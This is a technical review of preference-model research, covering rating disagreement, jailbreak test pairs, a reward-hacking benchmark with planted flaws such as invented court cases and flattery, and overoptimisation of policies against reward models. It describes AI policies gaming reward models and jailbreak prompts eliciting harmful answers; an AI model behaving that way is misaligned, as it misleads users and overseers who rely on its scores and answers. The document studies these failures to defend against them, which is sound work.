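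Extreme disagreement is a better sign of a contested request. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict the distribution of people's 1-to-5 ratings of an answer. They used it to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, by how likely the answers were to draw both 1s and 5s. Of the 50 most divisive prompts, 21 involved disagreement over whether to comply or refuse. But extreme disagreement doesn't show which answer is harmful. Someone who thinks a refusal is unjustified may rate it 1, so ratings of the refusal can be as widely spread as ratings of the answer that complies, and risk-averse scoring would penalise both.

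### Matching the distribution of ratings

Wang and colleagues compared the diffusion model's sampled scores for each HelpSteer2 answer with its human ratings. Their main measure was the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the predicted scores would have to move to match the human ratings. If every predicted score is 2 and three people gave 1, 1 and 4, the distance is (1 + 1 + 2)/3, or about 1.33.

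The diffusion model had the lowest average distance for both helpfulness and correctness. For helpfulness, its distance was 0.80, compared with 1.03 both for predicting the same overall distribution of ratings for every answer and for predicting a single score per answer. For correctness, its distance was 0.85, compared with 1.02 and 1.00 respectively. But two other measures, which ignore how far a wrong prediction is from the right rating, slightly favoured the overall distribution on correctness.

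These baselines are too simple to show whether the model can predict which answers people disagree about. It could beat the overall distribution by predicting which answers are good, and beat the single score by predicting any spread at all. A stronger baseline would give each answer its own mean but use the same spread for all answers.

The lowest achievable distance is also above zero, because three to five ratings are a small sample of opinion. If opinion on an answer were spread evenly over the five-point scale, even a perfect prediction would have an average distance of 0.74 from four ratings. This minimum is lower where people agree more, so without an estimate of it for HelpSteer2, it is hard to tell whether 0.80 is close to the best possible result.

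Wang and colleagues also checked whether the model's sampled scores fall into separate groups more often when people disagree. This happened for 38% of answers whose helpfulness ratings were within one point of each other, 56% of those whose ratings spanned two or more points, and 63% of those that drew both low and high ratings. The rate rises with disagreement, as it should, but 38% is a high rate of apparent false alarms. Some of these may reflect real disagreement, because if 30% of people dislike an answer, four raters will include none of them 24% of the time. Still, separate groups are weak evidence of disagreement about any one answer. These figures imply that they raise the probability of human ratings spanning two or more points from the 43% base rate to only 53%.

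### Finding the pairs that divide people

Zhang and colleagues directly tested how well different models could distinguish divisive pairs, on which annotators had strong preferences in both directions, from pairs on which annotators agreed. They used the AUROC, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one, with 0.5 expected from guessing.

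| Model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single score (small gap taken as a sign of disagreement) | 0.40–0.49 | 0.48–0.49 |
| Normal distributions with Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Normal distributions with Zhang and colleagues' loss | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Predicted distribution over ratings from 1 to 5 | – | 0.65 |

All the distributional models did better than chance, while every single-score model did slightly worse than chance. Even the best model got about one comparison in three wrong. The distributional model trained with the original loss was also poor at its main task, choosing the answer that annotators preferred only 53% of the time on MultiPref. Zhang and colleagues' version chose it 66% of the time, about as often as the single-score models.

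Their version learns from ties and from the difference between slight and strong preferences. It also allows for the fact that the same person judges both answers, by giving the difference between the two scores a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2-2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_b}$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between the scores. If people who like one answer also tend to like the other, *ρ* is positive and the difference varies less. Zhang and colleagues set *ρ* in proportion to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. This only partly solves the problem of the two answers that open with a joke. Everyone prefers the first of those answers, so nobody calls a tie and *ρ* stays at zero, even though opinions of the two answers are almost perfectly correlated.

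Prompted judges, which many compositional models rely on, also give little sign of when annotators disagree. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner for 74% of the divisive pairs and 73% of the pairs where annotators agreed on a preference. It picked a winner for only 43% of the pairs that most annotators called a tie.

### Measures that don't need repeated ratings

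Siththaranjan and colleagues' *r*² is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers' means. It can be computed from a distributional model alone. With normal distributions, *r*² was much lower for the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data (0.53) than for data labelled only for helpfulness (0.89) or only for harmlessness (0.77).

A low *r*² can therefore be a sign of mixed labelling instructions, but careless annotators or a divided population would also lower it. It falls too if the means move closer together, as they might when the most helpful answers are also the most harmful and the two judgements cancel out. No single threshold identifies a conflicted dataset. With ten bins instead of normal distributions, *r*² was already 0.53 for the harmlessness data alone.

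Fang and colleagues trained on datasets with several votes per pair, but measured calibration on two benchmarks without repeated ratings. They found that the predicted means and standard deviations are strongly correlated in a model without anchor labels, and that anchor labels weaken this correlation. They take this as a sign that the anchors separate quality from uncertainty. However, quality and disagreement may really be correlated, for instance if people agree more about excellent answers than about mediocre ones. Finding out would require repeated ratings of each answer.

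### Several models that vote like the annotators

Another approach is to train several ordinary preference models that disagree in the same proportions as people do. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of models that score the first answer higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The paper measures error as the average squared difference between the two shares.

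In principle, a small ensemble is enough to approximate the annotators' vote shares. Drawing *k* people's views at random, as in an opinion poll, estimates each vote share with a mean squared error of at most 1/(4*k*), so eight views would bring the error down to about 0.03. However, Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated ensemble in general, even for a single prompt with known vote shares. Their practical method adds one model at a time. Each new model trains on the gap between the annotators' vote shares and those of the current ensemble, and the method then refits the weights of all the models.

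The test used held-out prompts from four datasets, one of which had scores from models instead of people. Ensembles of two to four models had a lower error than any single model could achieve with an all-or-nothing vote on each pair. That is a low bar, because if annotators split 60/40, an all-or-nothing vote for the majority has a squared error of 0.4², or 0.16, while a Bradley–Terry model that predicts 60% has no error. The result therefore doesn't show that several models match vote shares better than one ordinary model trained on those shares.

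Matching every vote share also doesn't reveal which camps exist. Compare two populations ranking three answers:

| Population | Half the people | The other half | Never ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | C, B, A | B |
| Second | B, A, C | C, A, B | A |

Both populations split 50/50 on every pair, so an ensemble that reproduces either one is perfectly calibrated for both. But a cautious developer who wants an answer that nobody ranks last would have to choose B for the first population and A for the second. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't settle such questions, and suggest asking people to rank larger sets of answers.

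An ensemble that reproduces dissent may also include a model with views that most people would reject. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove such outliers with a limited loss of calibration, but the guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. The theorem limits outliers to half of the ensemble's weight only if they disagree with people more than three times as often as the best single model does. MultiPref's annotators side with the majority 63% of the time on average, so even the best single model disagrees with them at least 37% of the time. An outlier would therefore have to disagree with them more than 111% of the time, which is impossible.

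### Calibrating instead of retraining

Training on disagreement may add less than it seems, because an ordinary model can match people's votes better after a simple correction. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, tested this with classifiers that grade cyberbullying comments as mild, moderate or severe. These aren't preference models, but the dataset has five labels for each of 9,553 comments, and all five agree on only 4.1% of them. The Brier score here is the squared difference between the predicted and actual label shares, so lower is better:

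| Step | Brier score | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Train on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| Divide all output scores by one fitted number | 0.182 | 50% |
| Use a richer correction fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| Use a 12-parameter correction fitted to label shares | 0.144 | 67% |
| Train on label shares, then apply that correction | 0.137 | 70% |
| Estimated limit with five labels per comment | 0.069 | 100% |

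A single number that made the model less confident, chosen without information about how annotators had split, achieved half of the possible improvement. Training on the label shares added only the last 3 percentage points. On two other datasets, about irony and abuse, the single number achieved 63% and 27% of the possible improvement, and training on label shares raised these figures to 67% and 32%. The 12-parameter correction worked about as well when Bisharat and colleagues fitted it to one label per comment as when they fitted it to all five.

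But the better average fit did not help identify contested comments. The model's uncertainty separated them from the rest with an AUROC of 0.54, and the AUROC stayed close to chance after calibration. The fit was worst for unanimous comments (Brier scores of 0.32 to 0.34), because the models rarely predicted near-certainty, and best where annotators split three to two (0.06 to 0.07). The diffusion model similarly predicts disagreement for many answers on which people agree.

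Dividing all of a preference model's scores by the same number might make its predicted vote shares more accurate, but it would not protect the model from exploitation. The order of the answers would stay the same, so best-of-*n* would select the same answer.

When developers train on disagreement, the way they present the votes may matter. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026), image classifiers trained on one person's vote at a time predicted the full distribution of votes better than classifiers trained on each label's share of the votes, at every setting from 5 to 50 votes per image. With all the votes available, the two methods did equally well. Most preference datasets have five votes or fewer per item, so a similar gain is plausible there.

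### Whether named features explain disagreement

Compositional models suggest that people disagree because they give features different weights, even when they agree on how an answer scores on each feature. The HelpSteer2 ratings don't fit this explanation well. Correctness sounds more objective than helpfulness, but people's ratings of an answer's correctness differ by two or more points almost as often as their ratings of its helpfulness (42% against 43%). Some of this spread is probably due to some raters scoring more generously than others, but a model that averages the correctness ratings may still hide real disagreement.

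Differences in annotators' weights could explain other disagreements. Length and format, two of the most common causes Zhang and colleagues identified, are easy to measure, and a personal weight for length could capture which annotators want short answers. However, Zhang and colleagues built their list of causes by reading only pairs on which annotators disagreed. Annotators may also agree on many pairs that differ in length, so the list doesn't show how well a difference in length predicts disagreement.

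A stronger test would fit a separate set of weights for each annotator and check whether they predict that person's choices on new pairs better than shared weights do. The principal-component method described earlier fits personal weights from a few comparisons, but its directions have no agreed names. Xu and Jurgens review many models that give each annotator a separate output or a learned vector. These models can predict who will disagree, but a learned vector doesn't show why they disagree.

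Demographic groups are easier to name, but they are often poor substitutes for individuals. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does, and that adding demographic information to a model may bring only limited gains. Group differences can still matter, though. In the irony dataset that Bisharat and colleagues used, men and women called a similar share of items ironic, but their majority verdicts differed on 26% of items. A model trained on label shares fit both groups' judgements better than a calibrated model trained on majority labels. The gap between the groups barely changed, with Brier scores higher for women by 0.037 under the majority-trained model and 0.038 under the share-trained one, because a shared model makes the same prediction for an item whoever is judging it.

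### Ordinary answers and optimised ones

These rating studies did not select answers for being overrated by a preference model. If a model gave one answer in a hundred a score far too high and a spread far too narrow, its average Wasserstein distance and AUROC would barely change. But if a policy produces such answers at the same rate, best-of-16 sampling will include at least one on 15% of prompts, and best-of-256 on 92%. Selection will then favour those answers, even with risk-averse scoring.

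Rating studies also treat people's ratings as the truth. If every rater likes an answer that flatters them or hides an error well, a model that predicts a high mean and a narrow spread for that answer is accurate by this standard, but a policy can still exploit the model.

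## Tests on fixed pairs of answers

In a more direct test of exploitation, researchers give a preference model pairs of answers, one sound and one bad but superficially attractive, and count how often it scores the bad one higher. They don't have to train a policy, so they can compare many models with little compute. But the result depends heavily on which bad answers they choose.

### The 187 jailbreak pairs

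Siththaranjan and colleagues took jailbreak prompts that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had tried on ChatGPT and Claude. They kept the 187 prompts on which one chatbot had given a harmful answer and the other a safe one, and used those two answers as a pair. One prompt asks for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The safe answer apologises and refuses, while the harmful one starts writing the article. The ordinary preference model scored the article higher. The model that predicts normal distributions also gave the article a higher mean, but with a wider spread, so the refusal scored higher at the 1% quantile.

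All the preference models were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on comparisons from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured each model's helpfulness accuracy, which is how often it agrees with annotators about which of two answers to an ordinary prompt is more helpful. Guessing would give 50%. The counts and 95% confidence intervals here follow from the published percentages:

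| Model and ranking rule | Pairs with the harmful answer ahead | Jailbreak rate | 95% interval | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 98 | 52.4% | 45–59% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | 7 | 3.7% | 2–8% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, mixed labels | 47 | 25.1% | 19–32% | 68.2% |
| Normal distributions, mean | 57 | 30.5% | 24–37% | 68.4% |
| Normal distributions, 1% quantile | 38 | 20.3% | 15–27% | 66.4% |
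| Ten bins, mean | 60 | 32.1% | 26–39% | 66.2% |
| Ten bins, 1% quantile | 25 | 13.4% | 9–19% | 66.2% |

The whole improvement came from risk-averse scoring, which cut the ten-bin model's errors from 60 to 25 without lowering its helpfulness accuracy. When the two distributional models ranked answers by mean score instead, both put the harmful answer first more often than the ordinary model trained on the same mixed labels.

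A tie doesn't count as a jailbreak, so if the ten bins produced many ties, the jailbreak rate of 13.4% would be misleadingly low. But ties would also lower helpfulness accuracy, which stayed at 66.2%, so ties were probably rare.

With only 187 pairs, some of these differences could be chance. Because the models scored the same pairs, the strength of the evidence depends on how many pairs two models ranked differently. For the ordinary model and the risk-averse ten-bin model, that is at most 72 (47 + 25), which would mean they shared no errors. Even then, two equally error-prone models would produce a split as uneven as 47 to 25 only about 1% of the time, so the difference is probably real, at least for prompts like these. The gap between the ordinary model and the risk-averse normal model (47 errors against 38) could be chance, depending on how many errors they share. The ten-bin model's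 13 extra errors when ranked by its mean could also be chance. These estimates treat the prompts as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger if many prompts reuse the same template or request. They also leave out variation between training runs.

The model trained only on harmlessness labels made 7 errors without predicting any distribution, but it was useless for judging helpfulness. A developer who knows which instruction each annotator followed could train one model for each instruction and combine them, as Dai and colleagues do in *Safe RLHF*. With a perfect rule for choosing between them, the two models would reach a jailbreak rate of 3.7% and a helpfulness accuracy of 72.6%, both better than any distributional model's. A real rule would do worse, because jailbreak prompts are designed to hide the danger. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention combining two models but didn't test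 it. Their case for distributional models is strongest when nobody recorded which instruction each annotator followed.

### The relabelled training data

Risk-averse scoring probably worked largely because of how Siththaranjan and colleagues prepared the data. In the original HH-RLHF, annotators judged helpfulness mostly on harmless requests, and harmlessness mostly on prompts chosen to provoke harmful behaviour. Preference models trained on this data learned to score answers to dangerous prompts by harmlessness and answers to innocent prompts by helpfulness.

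To remove this clue, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset under the opposite instruction. When GPT-3.5 followed the same instruction as the original annotators, it agreed with 63% of their labels, which is similar to the agreement between researchers and annotators in the original project.

After the relabelling, the instruction behind a comparison no longer depends on the prompt, so the label on a dangerous request is about as likely to favour the detailed answer as the refusal. This is close to the strongest conflict a dataset can contain, and it affects the same kind of answer that the jailbreak test uses. A model that learns to represent conflict should do well here.

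We can't infer from the 25.1% or the 13.4% what would happen with the original labels. If a model trained on those labels identified a prompt as dangerous, it would give the harmful answer a low mean, and risk-averse scoring would add little. If it mistook a jailbreak for an innocent request, it would score the harmful answer by the helpfulness standard with a narrow spread, and risk-averse scoring would let the answer through. Disagreement among annotators might not widen the spread enough to prevent this, since MultiPref's annotators mostly agreed about harmlessness. A similar conflict could still arise naturally if annotators interpret the same instruction differently, which is the case Siththaranjan and colleagues have in mind.

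### The choice of pairs

In all 187 pairs, the safe answer is the right one. A preference model that scored every refusal above every substantive answer would therefore get a jailbreak rate of about zero. Helpfulness accuracy would reveal this flaw only if many of the ordinary comparisons paired a refusal with a useful answer. A more demanding test would include innocent requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, where refusing is wrong.

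The two answers in each pair also come from different chatbots. If Claude wrote most of the safe answers, for example, a preference model that scored Claude's style highly would get a low jailbreak rate without detecting harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't report how many of the safe answers each chatbot wrote. They also left out prompts that jailbroke both chatbots, which may be the strongest attacks.

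They did not train a policy against these preference models, but they expect that a policy trained on a model that ranks the harmful answer first would learn to give that answer. This is plausible, but a policy could also find high-scoring answers unlike any in the test. The test also had no attacker who adapted to the defence. The prompts had worked against ChatGPT or Claude, and nobody had designed them to produce answers with a high 1% quantile.

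### POPL on the same pairs

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested POPL on the same 187 pairs. POPL fits a varied set of scoring functions to the features of one frozen model, here Siththaranjan and colleagues' ordinary preference model. POPL ranked the harmful answer first in 33 pairs (17.6%) when it used the average of the functions' scores, and in 28 pairs (15.0%) when it used their 10th percentile. Helpfulness accuracy was 66.1% with the average and 65.7% with the 10th percentile.

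The rates of 15.0% and 13.4% differ by only three pairs, far too few to say whether POPL or the ten-bin model is better. The rates also come from different rules, one using a 10th percentile and the other a more cautious 1% quantile.

Unlike the distributional models, POPL does fairly well even without risk-averse scoring. Its average ranking made 14 fewer errors than the ordinary model whose features it uses. The two differ only in the last layer, so their errors probably overlap a lot, and if so, a gap of 14 is unlikely to be chance. The reason POPL did better is less clear, though a few functions with extreme scores may have dominated the average.

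Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also tested Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, which samples many versions of the last layer, favouring those that explain the comparisons well under the Bradley–Terry model. Ranking answers by their mean reward put the harmful one first in 53 pairs, and ranking by the 10th percentile did so in 52. Using the 10th percentile also cut helpfulness accuracy from 67.5% to 50.4%, which is no better than guessing. The spread between sampled layers reflects uncertainty about which layer is best, given limited data. It isn't designed to detect disagreement between two instructions, which the jailbreak test rewards.

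None of these results is an independent replication. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues appear to have copied the 2023 figures for the distributional models instead of training the models again, since the two sets of figures are identical. Neither paper repeats the test with a newer language model or with the original labels.

### General benchmarks

Benchmarks for preference models use many more comparisons and cover mathematics, factual questions and conversation as well as safety. In 2024, Dorka compared three models based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on RewardBench. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 83.6, ArmoRM 90.8 and QRM 91.2. ArmoRM combines named features without predicting a distribution, so comparing it with QRM is the closest test of what the quantiles add. QRM scored only 0.4 points higher overall and slightly lower on safety (91.1 against 92.2).

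Wang and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2026, with six scores from five benchmarks. These are some of their results for models with about 8 billion parameters, along with the average after leaving out RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons:

| Model | Output | Average of six scores | RMB | Average without RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | single score | 64.3 | 70.2 | 63.1 |
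| ArmoRM | weighted features | 62.3 | 64.6 | 61.9 |
| QRM | quantiles for each feature | 64.1 | 61.1 | 64.7 |
| URM | normal distribution for each feature | 66.1 | 65.7 | 66.1 |
| Diffusion model | sampled scores for each feature | 66.2 | 78.0 | 63.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | single score | 76.9 | 81.2 | 76.0 |

The diffusion model narrowly leads the other distributional and compositional models overall, but it falls behind both URM and QRM when RMB is excluded. Its lead over URM is smaller than the effect of random sampling. Across ten random seeds, it averaged 65.9, below URM's 66.1. Wang and colleagues also tuned its settings on RewardBench 2, one of the five benchmarks.

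They describe the comparison with ArmoRM and QRM as matched for data and backbone (the pretrained network each model is built on). But the backbone differs for QRM, because the version in their table uses Llama 3.1 and the diffusion model uses a network based on Llama 3. FsfairX is a closer match, since it is an ordinary preference model whose frozen network supplies the diffusion model's input. The diffusion model scored 1.9 points higher than FsfairX on average. However, the diffusion model's new layers also learned from 569,000 rated examples, so the extra data may explain some or all of the gain.

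Wang and colleagues also write that their diffusion model outperforms GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on JudgeBench, a test of whether a model can recognise the objectively correct answer. But in their main table it scores 58.6, below GPT-4o at 59.8 and Claude at 64.8. The claim matches only a separate breakdown, where the two chatbots have lower scores, probably because it used a different judging prompt.

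The strongest model in the table, Skywork-Reward-V2, outputs a single score. It leads the diffusion model by more than 10 points, far more than any gap between the distributional and compositional models. Wang and colleagues note that industrial preference models learn from tens of millions of curated comparisons, while theirs learned from a few hundred thousand examples. On these benchmarks, better training data seem to matter much more than the form of the output.

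### Predicted spread and harmful answers on RMB

RMB also shows that risk-averse scoring helped only slightly when the training data had not been relabelled to create a conflict. When the diffusion model had to pick the most harmless of three answers, ranking by the mean succeeded on 62.5% of prompts, and subtracting 0.4 standard deviations raised this to 62.8%. For helpfulness, the same penalty raised accuracy from 68.2% to 68.6%. These gains are far smaller than those in the jailbreak test, partly because the penalty is much milder than a 1% quantile. But the gain was no larger for harmlessness than for helpfulness, so there is little evidence that the spread is especially useful for identifying harmful answers.

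The spread was more useful for deciding when to trust the model. Wang and colleagues removed the 30% of answer pairs whose sampled scores overlapped most. Accuracy on the remaining pairs rose from 80.8% to 88.1% for helpfulness and from 74.0% to 78.5% for harmlessness. Even so, about 58% of the harmlessness errors were on the remaining pairs, where the model was relatively confident. Removing pairs at random would have left 70%. An ordinary preference model could also abstain when two scores are close, but Wang and colleagues don't report how well this would work.

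The choice of features or training data may affect how well a model judges harmlessness more than risk-averse scoring does. On RMB's tests of picking the most harmless answer, ArmoRM scored 49.7, the diffusion model 61.4 and GPT-4o 68.2. ArmoRM and the diffusion model learned from the same ratings. The diffusion model gives all 19 features equal weight, while ArmoRM's gate may have given safety too little, though the two models also differ in other ways.

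### Answers with a planted flaw

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a test aimed at reward hacking, which has nothing to do with most benchmark errors. Each of its 1,203 pairs has a sound answer and one with a flaw a policy might exploit. For 784 of the pairs, which concern law, policy and compliance, two New York lawyers wrote or revised the questions and sound answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each sound answer to add one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the results. The flawed answers are only 1% longer on average, so a preference for length can't explain many errors. The other 419 pairs come from an existing test of instruction-following.

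In one example, a tenant with broken heating and mould asks how to fight an eviction. The flawed answer gives much the same advice as the sound one but supports it with an invented court case. Other flaws include leaving out part of a legal test, agreeing with the outcome the user wants, and deleting words such as "likely" so that an uncertain conclusion sounds certain.

Eight ordinary preference models, with between 0.6 and 20 billion parameters, scored the sound answer higher in 68% to 84% of the test pairs. Accuracy varied widely by type of flaw. When the flawed answer reversed the burden of proof, six of the eight models ranked every pair correctly. When the flawed answer deleted the hedges, FsfairX ranked only 40% of pairs correctly and a 3-billion-parameter model only 21%. The largest model did worse overall than one with 3 billion parameters.

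Liu and colleagues tested no distributional or compositional models. The nearest evidence comes from RewardBench's Chat Hard category, the source of the 419 instruction-following pairs. In Dorka's comparison, both redesigns beat the ordinary model on this category, with ArmoRM scoring 76.8 and QRM 78.5 against its 65.1. But Liu and colleagues' best ordinary model ranked about 89% of the 419 pairs correctly, so these results don't show that either redesign is necessary.

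The redesigns' performance on the legal pairs is harder to predict. An invented court case might convince every annotator who doesn't look it up, leaving a distributional model no disagreement to detect. A compositional model could include a criterion that every cited case exists, but that criterion would work only if the judge could check the citations.

RewardHackBench also tests only flaws that its developers thought of. GPT-5-mini wrote the flawed legal answers as instructed, and they were not optimized to raise any preference model's score, whereas a policy's answers would be in training.

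### Correcting the last layer

Liu and colleagues used the same pairs to develop a repair, also called HARVE, which requires no further training. An ordinary preference model turns each answer into a vector **h** and computes the score as the product of **h** and a fixed vector of weights **w**. For each type of flaw that a model handles badly, HARVE finds the training pairs in which the flawed answer scored higher. It then averages the difference between the two answers' vectors, which gives a direction associated with that flaw. The edit changes only the weights:

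$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{new}}=\mathbf{w}-\alpha P\mathbf{w}$$

Here *P***w** is the part of **w** along the flaw directions. Setting *α* to 1 removes it, so movement along those directions no longer affects the score.

According to Liu and colleagues' table of results, the edit raised average accuracy on the targeted flaws from 62% to 86%, a gain of 24 points, although their text reports 21. On the other flaws, accuracy rose for five models and fell slightly for three. Removing only a direction associated with polished style didn't improve accuracy on the targeted flaws, so a preference for polish doesn't fully explain the original errors.

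These results are relevant to distributional and compositional models that keep a frozen network and replace its last layer. HARVE left the rest of each network unchanged, yet FsfairX's accuracy on the targeted flaws rose from 57% to 87%. The information needed to mark down many of the flawed answers was therefore already in **h**, but the original weights used it badly. The diffusion model takes the same network's output as its input, so it could in principle avoid these errors, but only if it learns to from its training data.

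However, the edit may create a new weakness. Liu and colleagues chose values of *α* between 1.1 and 2.5, and any value above 1 reverses the original preference instead of just removing it. A model that previously rewarded answers for dropping hedges may now penalise them for it. A policy trained against that model might then score higher by adding needless caveats, but Liu and colleagues didn't train a policy to test this.

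## Optimising against learned preference models

Training a policy against a preference model can expose errors that no fixed set of pairs contains, because the policy keeps moving towards whatever the model overrates. Researchers have tested this with very different amounts of optimisation, from only picking among sampled answers to updating a policy's weights over hundreds of rounds. Most use another model's output as the gold score, following Gao and colleagues.

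### Selecting answers by named features

Go and colleagues found that two compositional models trained on separate halves of the data still scored answers similarly at best-of-256, but two models can agree and both be wrong. Their overoptimisation test checks for this by treating two existing preference models as the gold standard, one for HH-RLHF and one for SHP, a dataset of online forum posts and replies. These gold models labelled the comparisons used to train each type of proxy model. Each proxy then chose the answer it scored highest from up to 256 candidates for each of 100 prompts.

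The gap between proxy and gold score widened with *n* for every proxy, but less for the compositional ones. Go and colleagues summarise this with the rank correlation between the average proxy score and the average gold score as *n* grows. The average proxy score rises with *n* by construction, so the correlation is 1 if the gold score also rises at every step, and lower otherwise. The table also gives the win rates from their best-of-16 comparison, which Claude 2 judged.

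| Preference model | Largest *n* in gold test | Rank correlation, HH-RLHF | Rank correlation, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 judge | 16 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81% | 67% |
| Compositional, Flan-T5 judge | 256 | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74% | 58% |
| Ordinary | 256 | 0.665 | 0.057 | 59% | 56% |
| Gold models (ordinary, more training data) | – | – | – | 83% | 62% |

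The GPT-3.5 version's near-perfect correlations cover only mild optimisation, because Go and colleagues couldn't afford to run it beyond best-of-16, which has a KL divergence of 1.8, compared with 4.5 for best-of-256. The correlation also doesn't measure how far the gold score moves. A value of 0.057 could mean that the gold score collapsed, or levelled off early and then fluctuated, which is quite likely with only 100 prompts.

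On SHP, the Flan-T5 version and the ordinary model had very different correlations but nearly the same win rate (58% and 56%, with standard errors of about 4 points). Perhaps the difference appears only with more than 16 answers, or Claude 2 and the gold model judge answers by different criteria. The SHP results also give some reason to doubt the gold model, because the answers it selected won 62% of the time, while those selected by the GPT-3.5 version won 67%, although Go and colleagues ran the GPT-3.5 version only once.

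The last row of the table also weakens the case for named features. On HH-RLHF, an ordinary model with more training data won 83% of the time, at least as often as either compositional model. Composition seems to have made up for a shortage of comparisons, so it may add little when they are plentiful.

The policy was also weak. It had 780 million parameters, and when asked what people can create with Java, it once answered only "Robots". A judge that rewards detail can easily improve such answers, but this is little evidence of how training would affect a policy that already writes detailed answers and can raise its score only by making them longer or more persuasive.

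One advantage of named features is that developers can see which ones raise the score during optimisation, whereas an ordinary preference model shows only the total. Go and colleagues found that detail and attention to the user's context rose more than readability, and attention to context ended highest. A developer who saw this could read the answers that scored well on context and check whether they deserved those scores.

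### Ensembles and the errors they share

Ensembles are meant to detect a preference model's epistemic uncertainty, which Gao and colleagues suspected causes most overoptimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested two cautious ways to combine the scores of several proxy models. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score from any member. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation uses the mean score minus a multiple of the variance between members.

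Suppose all five members of an ensemble score a sound answer 1.8, but one mistakenly scores a repetitive answer 6 while the other four score it 1. The repetitive answer's mean is 2.0, so averaging picks it. Its lowest score is 1, so the worst-case rule picks the sound answer. Its variance is 4, and subtracting a tenth of that from the mean leaves 1.6, so the uncertainty-weighted rule also picks the sound answer. But if all five members score the repetitive answer 6, all three rules pick it.

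Using best-of-*n*, Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts, which corresponds to a KL divergence of up to 8.4. Neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation, but plain averaging did when a quarter of the training labels were noisy. They also trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. This difference makes sense because best-of-*n* can choose only from what the original policy writes, while PPO can make very rare answers common. The main experiments used proxies with only 44 million parameters, but the findings held for larger models and datasets.

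Ensembles fail when every member overrates the same bad answer. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that optimising a policy for one preference model did not improve its score from another trained on the same data. The training data left a lot undetermined, so the models learned to score answers differently, and ensembles make use of those differences. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately, from different random seeds, did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both kinds beat a single model. But some reward hacking survived in every ensemble because all the members made similar errors.

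*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) has since given a theoretical explanation. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it converges to the best policy for the members' average score. This is the policy people want if the members' errors cancel out, but if the members share a bias, the policy converges to the biased target instead.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each member's error has a shared part *b* and an independent part with standard deviation *s*. The typical error of the average of *k* members is then

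$$\sqrt{b^2+\frac{s^2}{k}}$$

With a shared error of *b* = 0.5 and an independent error of *s* = 1 for each member, one model has a typical error of 1.12, four have 0.71 and sixteen have 0.56. Adding more members can't bring it below 0.5. The differences between members depend only on *s*, so penalising those differences doesn't reduce the shared error. Separate pretraining probably helps by making some of the shared errors independent, but it can't remove a bias that all the members learned from the annotators, such as a preference for long answers.

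Ensembles that need less compute may work about as well as larger ones, at least when their members share the same pretraining. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three separate preference models with a single network that had three output layers. All used the same 1.3-billion-parameter base model, OPT, and a 6.7-billion-parameter version supplied the gold score. Over 15 epochs of PPO, the gold score under a single proxy rose and then fell. Both ensembles did better than the single proxy, and their results were similar. Because the separate models shared their pretraining, this comparison does not cover the more varied ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues found to be better.

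### Limiting how much one answer can earn

A KL penalty can fail when the preference model makes a few very large errors, as Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. Suppose the original policy writes a certain kind of nonsense once in a million answers, and the preference model overrates it by 1,000 points. A new policy that writes this nonsense in 1% of its answers gains 10 points per answer on average. Its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.08, so a typical penalty would be tiny compared with that gain. An ensemble of preference models would help only if its members scored the nonsense differently.

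Fu and colleagues' method, PAR, limits the gain directly. It compares each answer with a reference answer and uses the Bradley–Terry probability that people would prefer the new one as the reward. This probability can't exceed 1, so the nonsense in the example could raise the average by at most 0.01. The incentive to increase the score also shrinks as the score rises, since a lead of 3 points over the reference gives a reward of 0.95 and a lead of 6 gives 0.998.

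PAR can only reduce how strongly reinforcement learning pushes towards the most extreme scores. It doesn't identify which answers the preference model overrates. With a fixed reference, it leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so it can't improve best-of-*n*.

### Policies trained on distributional models

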